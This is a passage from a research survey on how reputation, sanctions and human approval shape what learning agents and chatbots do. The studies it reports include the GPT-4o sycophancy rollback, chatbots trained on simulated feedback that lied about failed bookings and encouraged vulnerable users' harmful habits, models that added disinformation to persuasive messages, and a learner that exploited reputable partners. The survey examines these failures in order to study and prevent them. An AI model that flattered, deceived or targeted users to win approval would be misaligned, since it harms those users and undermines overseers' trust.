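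Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the usual exploration rate, $R_i$ is the agent's reputation, $\bar{R}$ is the average among its neighbours, and $\eta$ sets the strength and direction of the effect. Tanh keeps the adjustment between −1 and 1. If the usual rate is 2%, $\eta$ is 1 and reputations run from 0 to 100, an agent 50 points below its neighbours' average explores about 12% of the time, and one 50 points above it about 0.3%.

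In a Prisoner's Dilemma on a 200-by-200 grid, where each agent played its four nearest neighbours, cooperation increased when disreputable agents explored more and reputable ones explored less. Disreputable agents then had more chances to repair their reputations by trying cooperation, and reputable agents were less likely to damage theirs by trying defection. Cooperation fell when the researchers reversed the pattern.

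Part of this increase may not involve learning. An exploring agent picks each action half the time, so a habitual defector that explores in 12% of rounds will cooperate by chance in 6% of rounds, while a habitual cooperator that explores in 0.3% will defect by chance in fewer than 0.2%. Shifting exploration from cooperators to defectors would therefore produce more cooperative acts even if no agent changed its habitual action.

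In most of these simulations, reputation also entered the reward, as a share $\theta$ of the total:

$$f_i = (1-\theta)P_i + \theta\,\frac{R_i - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}\,P_{\max}$$

Here $P_i$ is the payoff from the four games and $P_{\max}$ is the highest payoff possible. The share was usually 60%, but Li, Zhu and colleagues found that the exploration rule still helped when they reduced the share to zero. The rule made less difference when reputation counted heavily in the reward. Cooperation rose further if reputation scores changed more when a disreputable agent cooperated or a reputable one defected. Cooperation was most fragile at intermediate rates of exploration, when random defections often broke up groups of cooperators.

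*Emergence of cooperation*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses reputation to decide how much weight an agent gives to its neighbours' payoffs. The agent learns from

$$F_i = (1 - \bar{\rho})\,\Pi_i + \bar{\rho}\,\bar{\Pi}$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average reputation of its four neighbours, from 0 to 1, $\Pi_i$ is its own average payoff, and $\bar{\Pi}$ is theirs. Among disreputable neighbours, the agent cares only about itself, and among highly reputable ones it cares only about them.

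Zhao and colleagues describe reputation here as shaping the use of information and not as an incentive. But $F_i$ is the reward in the learning rule, so a reputable neighbourhood does change what the agent is trying to maximise. How much it has to change depends on the temptation to defect. Let $d$ be the extra payoff from defecting against one neighbour, on a scale where mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection earns 0. Cooperating lowers the agent's own average payoff by $d$ and raises its neighbours' average by $(1+d)/4$. It pays if

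$$\bar{\rho}\,\frac{1+d}{4} > (1-\bar{\rho})\,d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \bar{\rho} > \frac{4d}{1+5d}$$

The neighbours' average reputation has to exceed 0.27 when $d$ is 0.1, and 0.54 when $d$ is 0.42. On a 100-by-100 grid, the whole population could learn to cooperate when $d$ was 0.42 or less. Just above that, cooperation collapsed abruptly. At 0.47, about 80% of agents cooperated in some runs and none did in others, depending on whether clusters of cooperators survived the early stages and grew.

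These agents would not sustain cooperation in the dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Subtracting 1 from each payoff gives 2, 1, 0 and −1, which corresponds to a temptation of $d = 1$, far above the level at which cooperation collapsed. At this temptation, an agent does better by cooperating only if its neighbours' average reputation exceeds two-thirds. With a reputation bonus of large enough weight, an agent in the same dilemma can do better by cooperating whatever its neighbours' reputations.

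### Differentiating through other agents' judgements

Lin and colleagues give the agent no bonus for reputation. Their agent learns only from the costs and benefits of the donation game, but it calculates how its acts affect later rewards through other agents' judgements. In the example with agents A, B and C, let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable numbers that determine A's policy, $a$ for its gift to B, $\sigma$ for B's signal, $s$ for A's reputation and $g$ for C's later gift to A. If giving costs $c$ per unit and receiving is worth $b$, this part of the gradient is

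$$-c\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta} + b\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial s}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \sigma}\,\frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}$$

The first term is A's immediate loss from giving more. The second multiplies the effect of A's gift on B's signal, the effect of that signal on A's reputation, and the effect of that reputation on C's gift.

Suppose giving one unit lowers an agent's reward by 1 and receiving one raises it by 3. If A gives B one more unit, B's signal about A rises by 0.8, A's reputation rises by the same amount, and C's gift to A rises by 0.5 for each unit of reputation. A loses 1 and eventually gains 3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2, so A should give more. If C's gift rose by only 0.3 per unit of reputation, A would gain 0.72 and should give less. The full calculation adds up every such chain of effects in an episode, including those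 that begin with A's own signals about others.

Agent A can't see the rules that other agents follow, so it learns to predict their gifts and signals from their past public actions. It then holds these models fixed and trains against them. It uses differentiation to find which small change in its own behaviour would increase its reward, instead of waiting for chance variation to reveal the connection.

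In the most demanding test, the learner had to choose both its gifts and its signals. It interacted with one agent that never gave and another that gave more when it and its partner both had good reputations. The learner reached about 99% of the reference score for full cooperation. TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned to give almost nothing. So did a method that scales each agent's reward by its reputation, which suggests that putting reputation into the reward isn't always enough to produce cooperation.

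When no pair of agents met more than once, the method's score fell to 79%. The learner began sending the same signal whatever the donor had done, although its gifts still depended on the recipient's reputation. Part of its earlier success had come from repeated dealings with the same partners rather than from reputation among strangers. In a separate test of gifts alone, the method scored 93% to 95% in groups of 5 to 30 agents.

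The learner was always alone among agents with fixed rules, whose behaviour is much easier to predict than that of agents that are also learning. It was also self-interested, and in a version based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned to exploit partners in good standing for the highest payoff. An agent that understands how reputation works may use that knowledge to cooperate or to find out when it can cheat safely.

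### Learning what the group punishes

Punishment can make the cost of an act arrive sooner than the slow effects of a bad reputation. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn from one another's punishments. An agent can punish any other agent within range by firing a beam at it. A public record stores every occasion when one agent could have punished another, as a list of four items:

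$$(i,\, j,\, c,\, z)$$

Here agent $i$ had the chance to punish agent $j$, $c$ is what $i$ could observe at the time, and $z$ is 1 if $i$ fired and 0 otherwise. In these games, agents change colour according to their recent behaviour, so an observer can judge an agent without having seen what it did. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to meeting a child with a chocolate-covered face after a cookie has gone missing.

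Each agent uses the record to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would approve or disapprove of what another agent is doing. The agent also has an internal motive to punish as the group would, so it learns both to avoid punishment and to give it. This addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that a selfish agent would rather leave punishing to others because it takes time and effort.

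A norm can begin by accident. If agents that eat without contributing happen to be punished slightly more than others, the classifiers learn the difference and the agents start punishing free riders deliberately, which adds clearer examples to the record. Vinitsky and colleagues call this process a bandwagon effect. In two games that required collective effort, it helped agents cooperate in the same way as one another, reduced free riding and raised the average return.

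In the record, an agent that could have punished but did not counts as approving, even if it was busy collecting food, so a group of inattentive agents could make harmful behaviour look acceptable. However, agents don't need to reveal their rewards to one another, so the method could suit cars from competing companies. Human drivers could contribute to the same record by honking.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied agents foraging where a poisonous berry harmed their health only after a delay. The agents learned to avoid the berry better when eating it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished those that ate it.

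The delay matters a lot to an agent that discounts later rewards. Suppose a poisonous berry does 10 points of damage after 50 steps and the discount factor is 0.9. When the agent eats the berry, the damage counts for only about 0.05 points. An immediate punishment of 1 point counts about 20 times as much, although it is only a tenth the size of the damage.

Köster and colleagues then added a taboo on a harmless berry. Although this rule was pointless, it raised the group's returns further because it helped agents learn to enforce and follow rules in general, likely by giving them more violations to practise on. This practice helps only if the group also has a useful rule, since enforcing the pointless rule alone would lower returns.

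### Judging the norms themselves

In nearly all these models, researchers decided in advance what earned a good reputation. Cooperating raised it on the two large grids, sparing the last apples raised it in Harvest, and Hughes and colleagues assumed that everyone knew cleaning was good. Even the agents in *The Reciprocity Gradient* only had to discover which rules their opponents already used. These worlds are also simpler than their populations suggest, since each of the 40,000 agents on one grid interacts with only four neighbours and chooses between two actions.

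Vinitsky and colleagues come closest to letting agents make their own rules, but the bandwagon effect does not favour good rules. If agents happened to punish cleaners more often than free riders, it could strengthen a norm against cleaning. Hughes and colleagues suggest letting groups compete so that those with wasteful norms die out. That would select for a high total return, which a group can achieve while treating some members unfairly. In Harvest, for example, the widest gossip produced the largest but least equal harvest.

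Good norms can also go out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots trained on material such as old children's stories could perpetuate norms that people have dropped. A public record of sanctions could have the same effect if the classifier gave old punishments as much weight as recent ones.

Another assumption is that agents are honest. Wu and Silva had their agents report opinions truthfully, but note that strategic agents might smear competitors or hide unfavourable information about themselves. Lin and colleagues' experiments show why this matters, because their learner chose signals for its own benefit and could gain by improving the reputation of a partner that would then give it more.

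It remains unclear whether agents built on language models would behave like these simpler learners. In *Learning to Make Friends*, Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025) gave such agents rewards for social success in a simulated online community. The agents could post, comment, send private messages or do nothing, and they could like or dislike what others wrote. One of the rewards combined activity and approval:

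$$R = (1-\beta)\,\frac{\text{posts}}{\text{actions}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\left(\frac{\text{likes} - \text{dislikes}}{\text{posts} \times (n-1)}\right)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents and $\beta$ sets how much approval counts. The formula gives an ignored post an approval score of 0.5 and a post that everyone likes 0.88. If $\beta$ is 0.5, an agent that uses every action to write posts that everyone ignores earns 0.75, while one that uses half its actions to write posts that everyone likes earns only 0.69. Agents may therefore score well by posting constantly, which makes the score a poor measure of reputation.

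The agents adapted without retraining, by using descriptions of their earlier results and, in some runs, tips from a coach. With coaching, they formed stable relationships and social networks that resembled real online communities. But Schneider and colleagues did not put them in a dilemma where they had to give something up for a good reputation. Language models have also been trained on much text about gossip, loyalty and punishment before they meet another agent, so they might cooperate without any reward for reputation, or be able to fake it in more ways.

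## When agents learn to seek approval

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the update was a large-scale trial of adding approval to an ordinary reward.

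### The GPT-4o update

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Later that week, it gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a new reward, changes to memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

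Changes that are harmless separately can together lead an agent to favour flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.2 points more than a flattering one, while users rate the flattering one 0.4 points higher. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward and the ratings for 20%, the honest answer still scores higher by 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08. Now suppose the model also remembers enough about each user to tailor its flattery, and the gap in ratings widens to 0.9 points. The flattering answer then scores higher by 0.18 − 0.16 = 0.02, although neither the ratings nor the memory would have changed the result alone.

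OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happened in general. Neither account describes an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought any use of thumbs-up data was risky. OpenAI still considered the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

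Most of OpenAI's tests before the release were poorly suited to finding this problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users given the new model seemed to like it. These tests relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so they measured much the same thing as the new reward, and a model that had learned to please people should do well on them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

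Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process, committed to blocking releases over bad behaviour even when user tests look good, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Weighting long-term satisfaction should help when users later regret following flattering advice, but an agent trying to satisfy users months from now also has more time to influence what they want.

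### Why optimisation favours bias

Majid Ghasemi and Mark Crowley describe the underlying problem in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*. They write the rating that evaluator $m$ gives an action as

$$r_t^{(m)} = R^*(s_t,a_t) + b_m(s_t,a_t) + \epsilon_t^{(m)}$$

Here $R^*$ is the true reward, which the agent never observes, $b_m$ is the evaluator's systematic bias, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Averaging ratings from more people reduces the noise but not a bias they share. Suppose the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 2 points, and every evaluator adds 0.5 points to flattering answers. Averaging 100 ratings reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.2, but flattering answers still get the extra 0.5.

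The harm depends on how hard the agent optimises. Suppose a chatbot adds an amount $f$ of flattery to its answers. Users give it a bonus of $f$, while the true quality falls by $f^2/2$, because a little flattery does little harm and a lot does much more. The rating therefore changes by $f - f^2/2$:

| Flattery | Change in rating | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.375 | −0.125 |
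| 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Increasing flattery from 0 to 0.5 raises the rating by 0.375 and lowers quality by 0.125. Increasing it from 0.5 to 1 raises the rating by only 0.125 and lowers quality by another 0.375. An agent that fully optimises the rating goes to 1, where the rating is highest. Stopping early limits the damage, and DeepSeek restricted its training on predicted preferences for a similar reason. Unlike hacking an internalized reward, this failure can happen even when the agent predicts approval correctly, because the error is in people's judgement.

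Ghasemi and Crowley prove that the agent's losses keep growing. Their result concerns regret, the total reward that an agent misses by not always choosing the best action. Suppose that the action people approve of most has a true reward $\Delta$ below that of the best action. If the agent's regret in terms of approval grows slowly, its regret in terms of true reward after $T$ choices is at least

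$$T\Delta - O\left(\sqrt{T \ln T}\right)$$

The second term is at most some multiple of $\sqrt{T \ln T}$, which becomes negligible compared with $T$ as $T$ grows. The agent can keep its regret in approval low only by taking the most-approved action nearly every time, and it loses $\Delta$ each time.

Suppose honest advice has a true reward of 1 and an approval score of 1, while flattering advice has a true reward of 0.4 and an approval score of 1.5. An agent that gives honest advice in 100 of its first 1,000 choices has missed 50 points of approval and lost 900 × 0.6 = 540 points of true reward. If 300 of its first 10,000 choices are honest, it has missed 150 points of approval and lost 5,820 points of true reward. An agent that learned more slowly to seek approval would have lost less true reward, because it would have given honest advice more often.

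The proof covers an agent that chooses repeatedly from a fixed list of actions, and it applies only if the bias changes which action scores highest. In the example, flattery earns a bonus of 1.1 points. With a bonus of 0.5, flattering advice would score 0.9, so the agent would give honest advice and lose nothing. A bias that raises every answer's score equally is also harmless. The damage from approval therefore depends on how large people's biases are and which answers they favour.

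### Models trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a chatbot learns when some users reward harmful answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. In each round, they treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and trained the model on both.

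At first, the researchers made every user exploitable. The model learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because the user couldn't see the error. It also learned to encourage users who wanted to drink, gamble or steal, and to agree with extreme political opinions. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned harmful behaviour too.

Williams and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of user in therapy-like conversations. Vulnerable users approved when the chatbot encouraged their harmful habits, and their profiles implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

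A chatbot can raise its average rating by giving harmful answers only to the users who rate them highly. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and give +1 to a harmful answer and −1 to a good one, while other users do the opposite. A chatbot that always gives good answers has an average rating of 0.96, and one that always gives harmful answers has −0.96. One that can tell the groups apart can get 1. The gain of 0.04 is easy to overlook in an average, but it is the only improvement in rating left to a chatbot that already gives good answers.

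The model learned to target vulnerable users even without being told they were gullible. In one follow-up test, these users differed from others only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to target them even faster. In another, the model started with the same information about every user, so it had to judge them from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. Half of the users in these follow-up tests were vulnerable, which made targeting easier to learn than if vulnerable users were rare.

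Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and talked users out of booking instead. The chatbot's written reasoning was a poor warning sign because it almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. The therapy conversations lasted only one turn, so optimizing approval only one step ahead would not have solved the problem either.

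Williams and colleagues designed the vulnerable users to reward harmful answers, and the booking tool in their experiments always failed. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn to target people when ratings reward it, but not how often real users' ratings would reward such targeting.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used simulated audiences with more ordinary personalities. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social-media posts based on real products, candidates and news articles. For each item, 20 simulated people compared two messages, and the model trained on the one that most of them preferred. In one version of the training, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. The models trained this way won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. El and Zou then used GPT-4o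 to check messages about 1,024 new items in each task for harmful content:

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresented the product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Campaign statements with populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
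| Posts with disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. The tenth rate, for disinformation in Llama's posts, fell after training.

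El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which make some of these changes look larger than they are. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by 40%, but only from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 13, and Qwen hardly got better at selling. The increase in disinformation in its posts, from about 17 to 49, is more convincing. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and education instead of by biography. Misrepresentation and populism rose again on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

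Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This shows that a model can learn to please real people by training with a simulated audience, but the participants did not buy the products, so they did not find out whether the descriptions were true. El and Zou note that real audiences can use outside knowledge and penalise false claims.

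### How much sycophancy comes from approval

Approval may not be the main reason that chatbots are sycophantic. Developers usually train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and only then train it on preferences between answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each of these stages in three models whose developers had published every stage. The table gives the scores before and after preference training:

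| Sycophantic behaviour | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validating the user or avoiding direct advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3 then went through a stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, after which its agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. This increase was larger than any caused by preference training, so sycophancy can also rise when training rewards correct answers rather than approval.

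These results are good evidence against blaming preference training for most sycophancy, but they don't show that approval is safe to optimise. The three models learned from comparisons their developers had already collected, so unlike the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, they could not keep trying new ways to please the people judging them. Some scores were also so high before preference training that they had little room to rise.

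Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguish sycophancy from appropriate agreement, since a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. In the three collections of human preferences they examined, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common result in all three.

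The bias is much stronger on some questions than on average. When users made invalid moral claims, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they like, but −2.3 in Community Alignment, a collection that researchers designed to study diverse values. The size and even the direction of the bias therefore depend on who is judging, what they are judging and how researchers ask them.

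Automated judges can be biased too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges that followed written grading instructions. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher when the instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played them down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect. Emphasising randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

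Information about the user had a larger effect, without any further training. Putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. This is consistent with OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

Training a model to agree less often is a poor remedy for sycophancy. Suppose a model changes its answer after 60% of objections, whether or not the user is right. Training it to do so only 10% of the time would make it less sycophantic, but it would also ignore most users who had found a real mistake. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) raises this concern. Developers therefore need to measure both how often a model abandons a correct answer and how often it corrects a wrong one. To keep a model from learning to please people, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest rebalancing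 preference data on the kinds of claim where people reward undeserved agreement, and Yang and colleagues recommend starting with the data for earlier stages of training.

### Weighting evaluators by trust

If some evaluators are more biased than others, an agent can learn whom to trust. The agent in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* gives each of its $M$ evaluators a weight $w_m$, which starts at $1/M$. At random moments, usually about one step in ten, it receives an independent check $z$ on how good its action was. It compares this with each evaluator's rating $y_m$ and updates the weights:

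$$w_m \leftarrow w_m \exp\left(-\eta\,|y_m - z|\right)$$

The number $\eta$ sets how severely the agent penalises a discrepancy. The agent then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and learns from the weighted average of the ratings, $\sum_m w_m y_m$.

Suppose eight flatterers rate a harmful action +1 and two honest evaluators rate it −1. The check gives −1 both times, and $\eta$ is 0.5. The honest evaluators agree with the check, so the agent leaves their weights alone before rescaling. The flatterers are wrong by 2, so the agent multiplies each of their weights by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37:

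| | Combined weight of flatterers | Combined weight of honest evaluators | Reward for the harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.60 |
| After one check | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.19 |
| After two checks | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.30 |

After two checks, the agent has learned to avoid the action, although 80% of its evaluators still approve of it. Each further check multiplies the ratio of the flatterers' weight to the honest evaluators' weight by 0.37. After five checks in total, the flatterers have less than 3% of the weight.

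Ghasemi and Crowley tested the method in three environments where 80% of the evaluators were biased. In a 10-by-10 grid, biased evaluators gave +10 for a worthless "candy" square and only −1 for stepping into lava, which had a true reward of −50. Agents that used the mean or median rating sought the candy, while the trust-weighting agent learned to behave safely. A single check in the lava was almost enough for the agent to discount the biased evaluators. Their ratings were wrong by 49, so with $\eta$ at 0.5 the agent divided their weights by more than 40 billion.

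In the second environment, the biased evaluators penalised a simulated one-legged robot for moving. A robot that averaged the ratings learned to stand still, while one that used trust weights learned to hop forward about as well as one trained on the true reward. In the third, where agents chose repeatedly among ten options, regret grew more and more slowly for an agent that used trust weights but at a steady rate for agents that relied on the majority.

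### Majorities and independent checks

The main alternative is to judge evaluators by how well they agree with one another. The median ignores a few extreme ratings, and the Dawid–Skene method estimates each evaluator's reliability from the consensus. Neither needs information about the true reward, so both require fewer resources than trust weights when most evaluators are honest. In the ten-option test, Dawid–Skene worked best when 20% of the evaluators were biased. But it failed once biased evaluators formed a majority, because honest evaluators then looked unreliable for disagreeing with them.

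Trust weights worked with either kind of majority, as long as some evaluators were honest. When all of them were biased, every method failed. Ghasemi and Crowley write that the agent then gives every evaluator a weight of zero, but under their rule the weights always add up to 1, so they can't all be zero. An agent with no honest evaluators would need a different rule to reject all the ratings.

The method's advantage over consensus depends on checks that track the truth. If the check in the earlier example shared the flatterers' bias and gave +1 each time, the honest evaluators' combined weight would fall from 20% to about 3% after two checks, and the agent would do worse than if it had not checked at all. According to the paper's list of settings, the checks in the robot test came from the true reward itself, so the test shows little about how the method would work with the rough checks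 available in practice.

Checks that are accurate on average but noisy also leave room for bias. Ghasemi and Crowley show that if the typical error of a check is $\sigma$, an evaluator must keep its bias below about $2\sigma$ to retain its influence. An honest evaluator's loss, its average difference from the check, is about $\sigma$, while the loss of an evaluator with a bias of $\delta$ is at least $\delta - \sigma$. The biased evaluator can do as well as the honest one only if $\delta - \sigma \le \sigma$. They conclude that strategic evaluators must become truthful, and in a simulation such evaluators reduced their bias to nearly zero. But if $\sigma$ is 0.5, the proof allows a bias of up to 1 point, enough to reverse the ranking of two answers that differ by less than that in quality.

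The checks also have to cover the subjects on which people are biased. In the grid, the agent used a check about lava to decide whom to believe about candy. This worked because the same evaluators were wrong about both. Someone who told the truth about lava but exaggerated the value of candy would have passed. Real people's biases can vary by subject, as the Chatbot Arena votes on moral claims suggest. An agent could keep separate weights for each subject, but it would then need enough checks on each one. Independent checks are easier to find for code or arithmetic, which a program can test, than for advice about a divorce.

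A developer could catch every false claim a chatbot makes about bookings by comparing its claims with the booking tool's records. But this check would have missed the chatbot that talked users out of booking, because that chatbot made no false claim about the result.

In the test environments, ten evaluators rated the same action, whereas usually only the user who receives a chatbot's answer rates it. A developer could still give less weight to users whose ratings had failed earlier checks. In the population that Williams and colleagues studied, this would reduce the reward for exploiting vulnerable users. But the chatbot would also learn less from those users, including from their complaints when it treated them badly.

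## Reward computed from what the agent is thinking

Comparing a chatbot's claims with a booking tool's records exposes a lie only if the lie appears in an answer. A reward that depended on what the chatbot was thinking could, in principle, also penalise an intention to mislead. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, argues that people's brains already contain rewards of this kind. In his account, people feel pleasure when they believe, or even just imagine, that someone they like or admire thinks well of them. He calls this innate reward Approval Reward, and has spent several years studying how it might work and whether an artificial agent should have something like it.

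### Friends, enemies and approval

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes Approval Reward as one of four rewards that people get from other people's feelings:

| | Their feelings in general | Their feelings about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: pleasant if they are happy, unpleasant if they suffer | Approval Reward: pleasant if they think well of you, unpleasant if they think badly of you |
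| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: pleasant if they suffer | Provocation Reward: pleasant if you annoy them |

Friendship here is a matter of degree, with strangers near zero. The reward also grows with physiological arousal, the heightened alertness that people feel around someone important to them. In simplified form, the reward from another person's opinion is

$$r = k\,a\,v$$

where $k$ runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, $a$ is the arousal, and $v$ is how well the other person seems to think of the learner. Suppose a compliment has $v = 1$. From a friend with $k = 0.8$ and $a = 0.5$, it is worth 0.4. From an equally well-liked celebrity who doubles the arousal, it is worth 0.8, and from a stranger with $k$ and $a$ both at 0.1, only 0.01. A fixed number for "well done" would miss these differences. The formula leaves out one of Byrnes's guesses, which is that separate groups of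 neurons handle friends and enemies, so that crossing zero changes the kind of behaviour as well as the sign of the reward.

Byrnes traces several motives to Approval Reward. People find it rewarding when a friend is pleased about something they did, so they want credit and avoid blame. This can make them want to help, but it can also lead them to hide problems, soften bad news and flatter. Being generally liked is rewarding for the same reason, so people seek status. Byrnes thinks that someone who brings a friend good news enjoys the friend's pleasure at that moment, and gains status only as a side effect. Other writers treat status as the real goal in all these cases, and Byrnes admits that both theories predict nearly the same behaviour.

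People also follow the norms of those they admire. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, because only the older teenagers' approval matters much to them. Punishing others for breaking norms is harder to explain. One reader objected that punishing a liar wins approval only if people already see punishment as a sign of valuing honesty, so a desire for approval couldn't have started the practice. Byrnes replied that people first get angry for ordinary reasons, such as when two sisters want different dinners and their parents will buy only one. Onlookers learn that people who get angry at something usually disapprove of it. After that, someone can impress an honest friend by getting angry at a liar. Byrnes hasn't worked out in detail what makes one person start to see another as an enemy.

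### Pride as imagined approval

If someone's friends like baggy jeans, putting on a pair can bring a brief thought of how the friends would react, and that thought is slightly rewarding even before any of them has reacted. Byrnes calls this pride. He guesses that some people turn their attention to imagined approval 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. He gives the example of rereading his own blog posts after someone important to him has praised them. He thinks he is imagining that person reading each paragraph and liking it.

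Byrnes uses the same idea to explain how people decide which of their desires are really theirs. Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If their friends admire walkers and find reading embarrassing, they will probably see the walk as what they truly want and the book as a bad habit. If their friends held the opposite opinions, it would be the other way around. In his account, thinking about oneself usually involves picturing oneself from the outside, so these thoughts feel good when other people would approve.

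The evidence for this part of the theory is mostly introspection and everyday observation. The brain-scan experiments on praise and money didn't test whether people reward themselves by imagining approval.

### How a thought can produce a reward

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent generalises only after receiving a reward. If it finds a bear in one dark cave, it may value other caves less. Byrnes calls this generalisation downstream of the reward. He proposes that the brain also generalises upstream, before it issues the reward.

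*Reward Function Design* (2025) explains the difference with a spider. Evolution can build a detector that responds to the sight of a large spider, but not one that responds to a spider a person only knows to be nearby. Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 whenever it sees a spider. When it first learns that a spider is behind it, it expects −0.8, because the situation resembles seeing one. No punishment arrives, so the estimate fades towards zero, just as a learned value can fade when praise stops. The agent learns that it can avoid the punishment by not looking at the spider.

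Suppose the agent also has a predictor that reads its internal state and learns to anticipate the spider detector's output. Thinking about a hidden spider activates many of the same concepts as seeing one, so the predictor gives a reading of 0.8 and the reward function issues a real reward of −0.8. The agent's estimate therefore stays at −0.8 no matter how often it closes its eyes.

The predictor must not unlearn the connection either. In Byrnes's account of how people recognise one another, the brain therefore stops training the predictor when there is no direct evidence to learn from, but keeps using it. In simplified form,

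$$\hat{d}(z) \leftarrow \hat{d}(z) + \alpha\,g\left[d - \hat{d}(z)\right]$$

where $z$ is the agent's internal state, $d$ is the detector's signal, $\hat{d}$ is the prediction, and $g$ is 1 when the senses provide direct evidence and 0 otherwise. For Approval Reward, the whole process would work roughly like this:

1. Innate detectors respond to a human face, voice or touch.
2. A predictor learns which patterns of thought occur when these detectors respond.
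3. Later, a thought about an absent friend activates the predictor.
4. Another learned readout picks out the feeling that the thought attributes to the friend. It can do this because the person has had similar feelings and has learned to recognise them.
5. The reward function combines this feeling with friendship and arousal and issues a reward.

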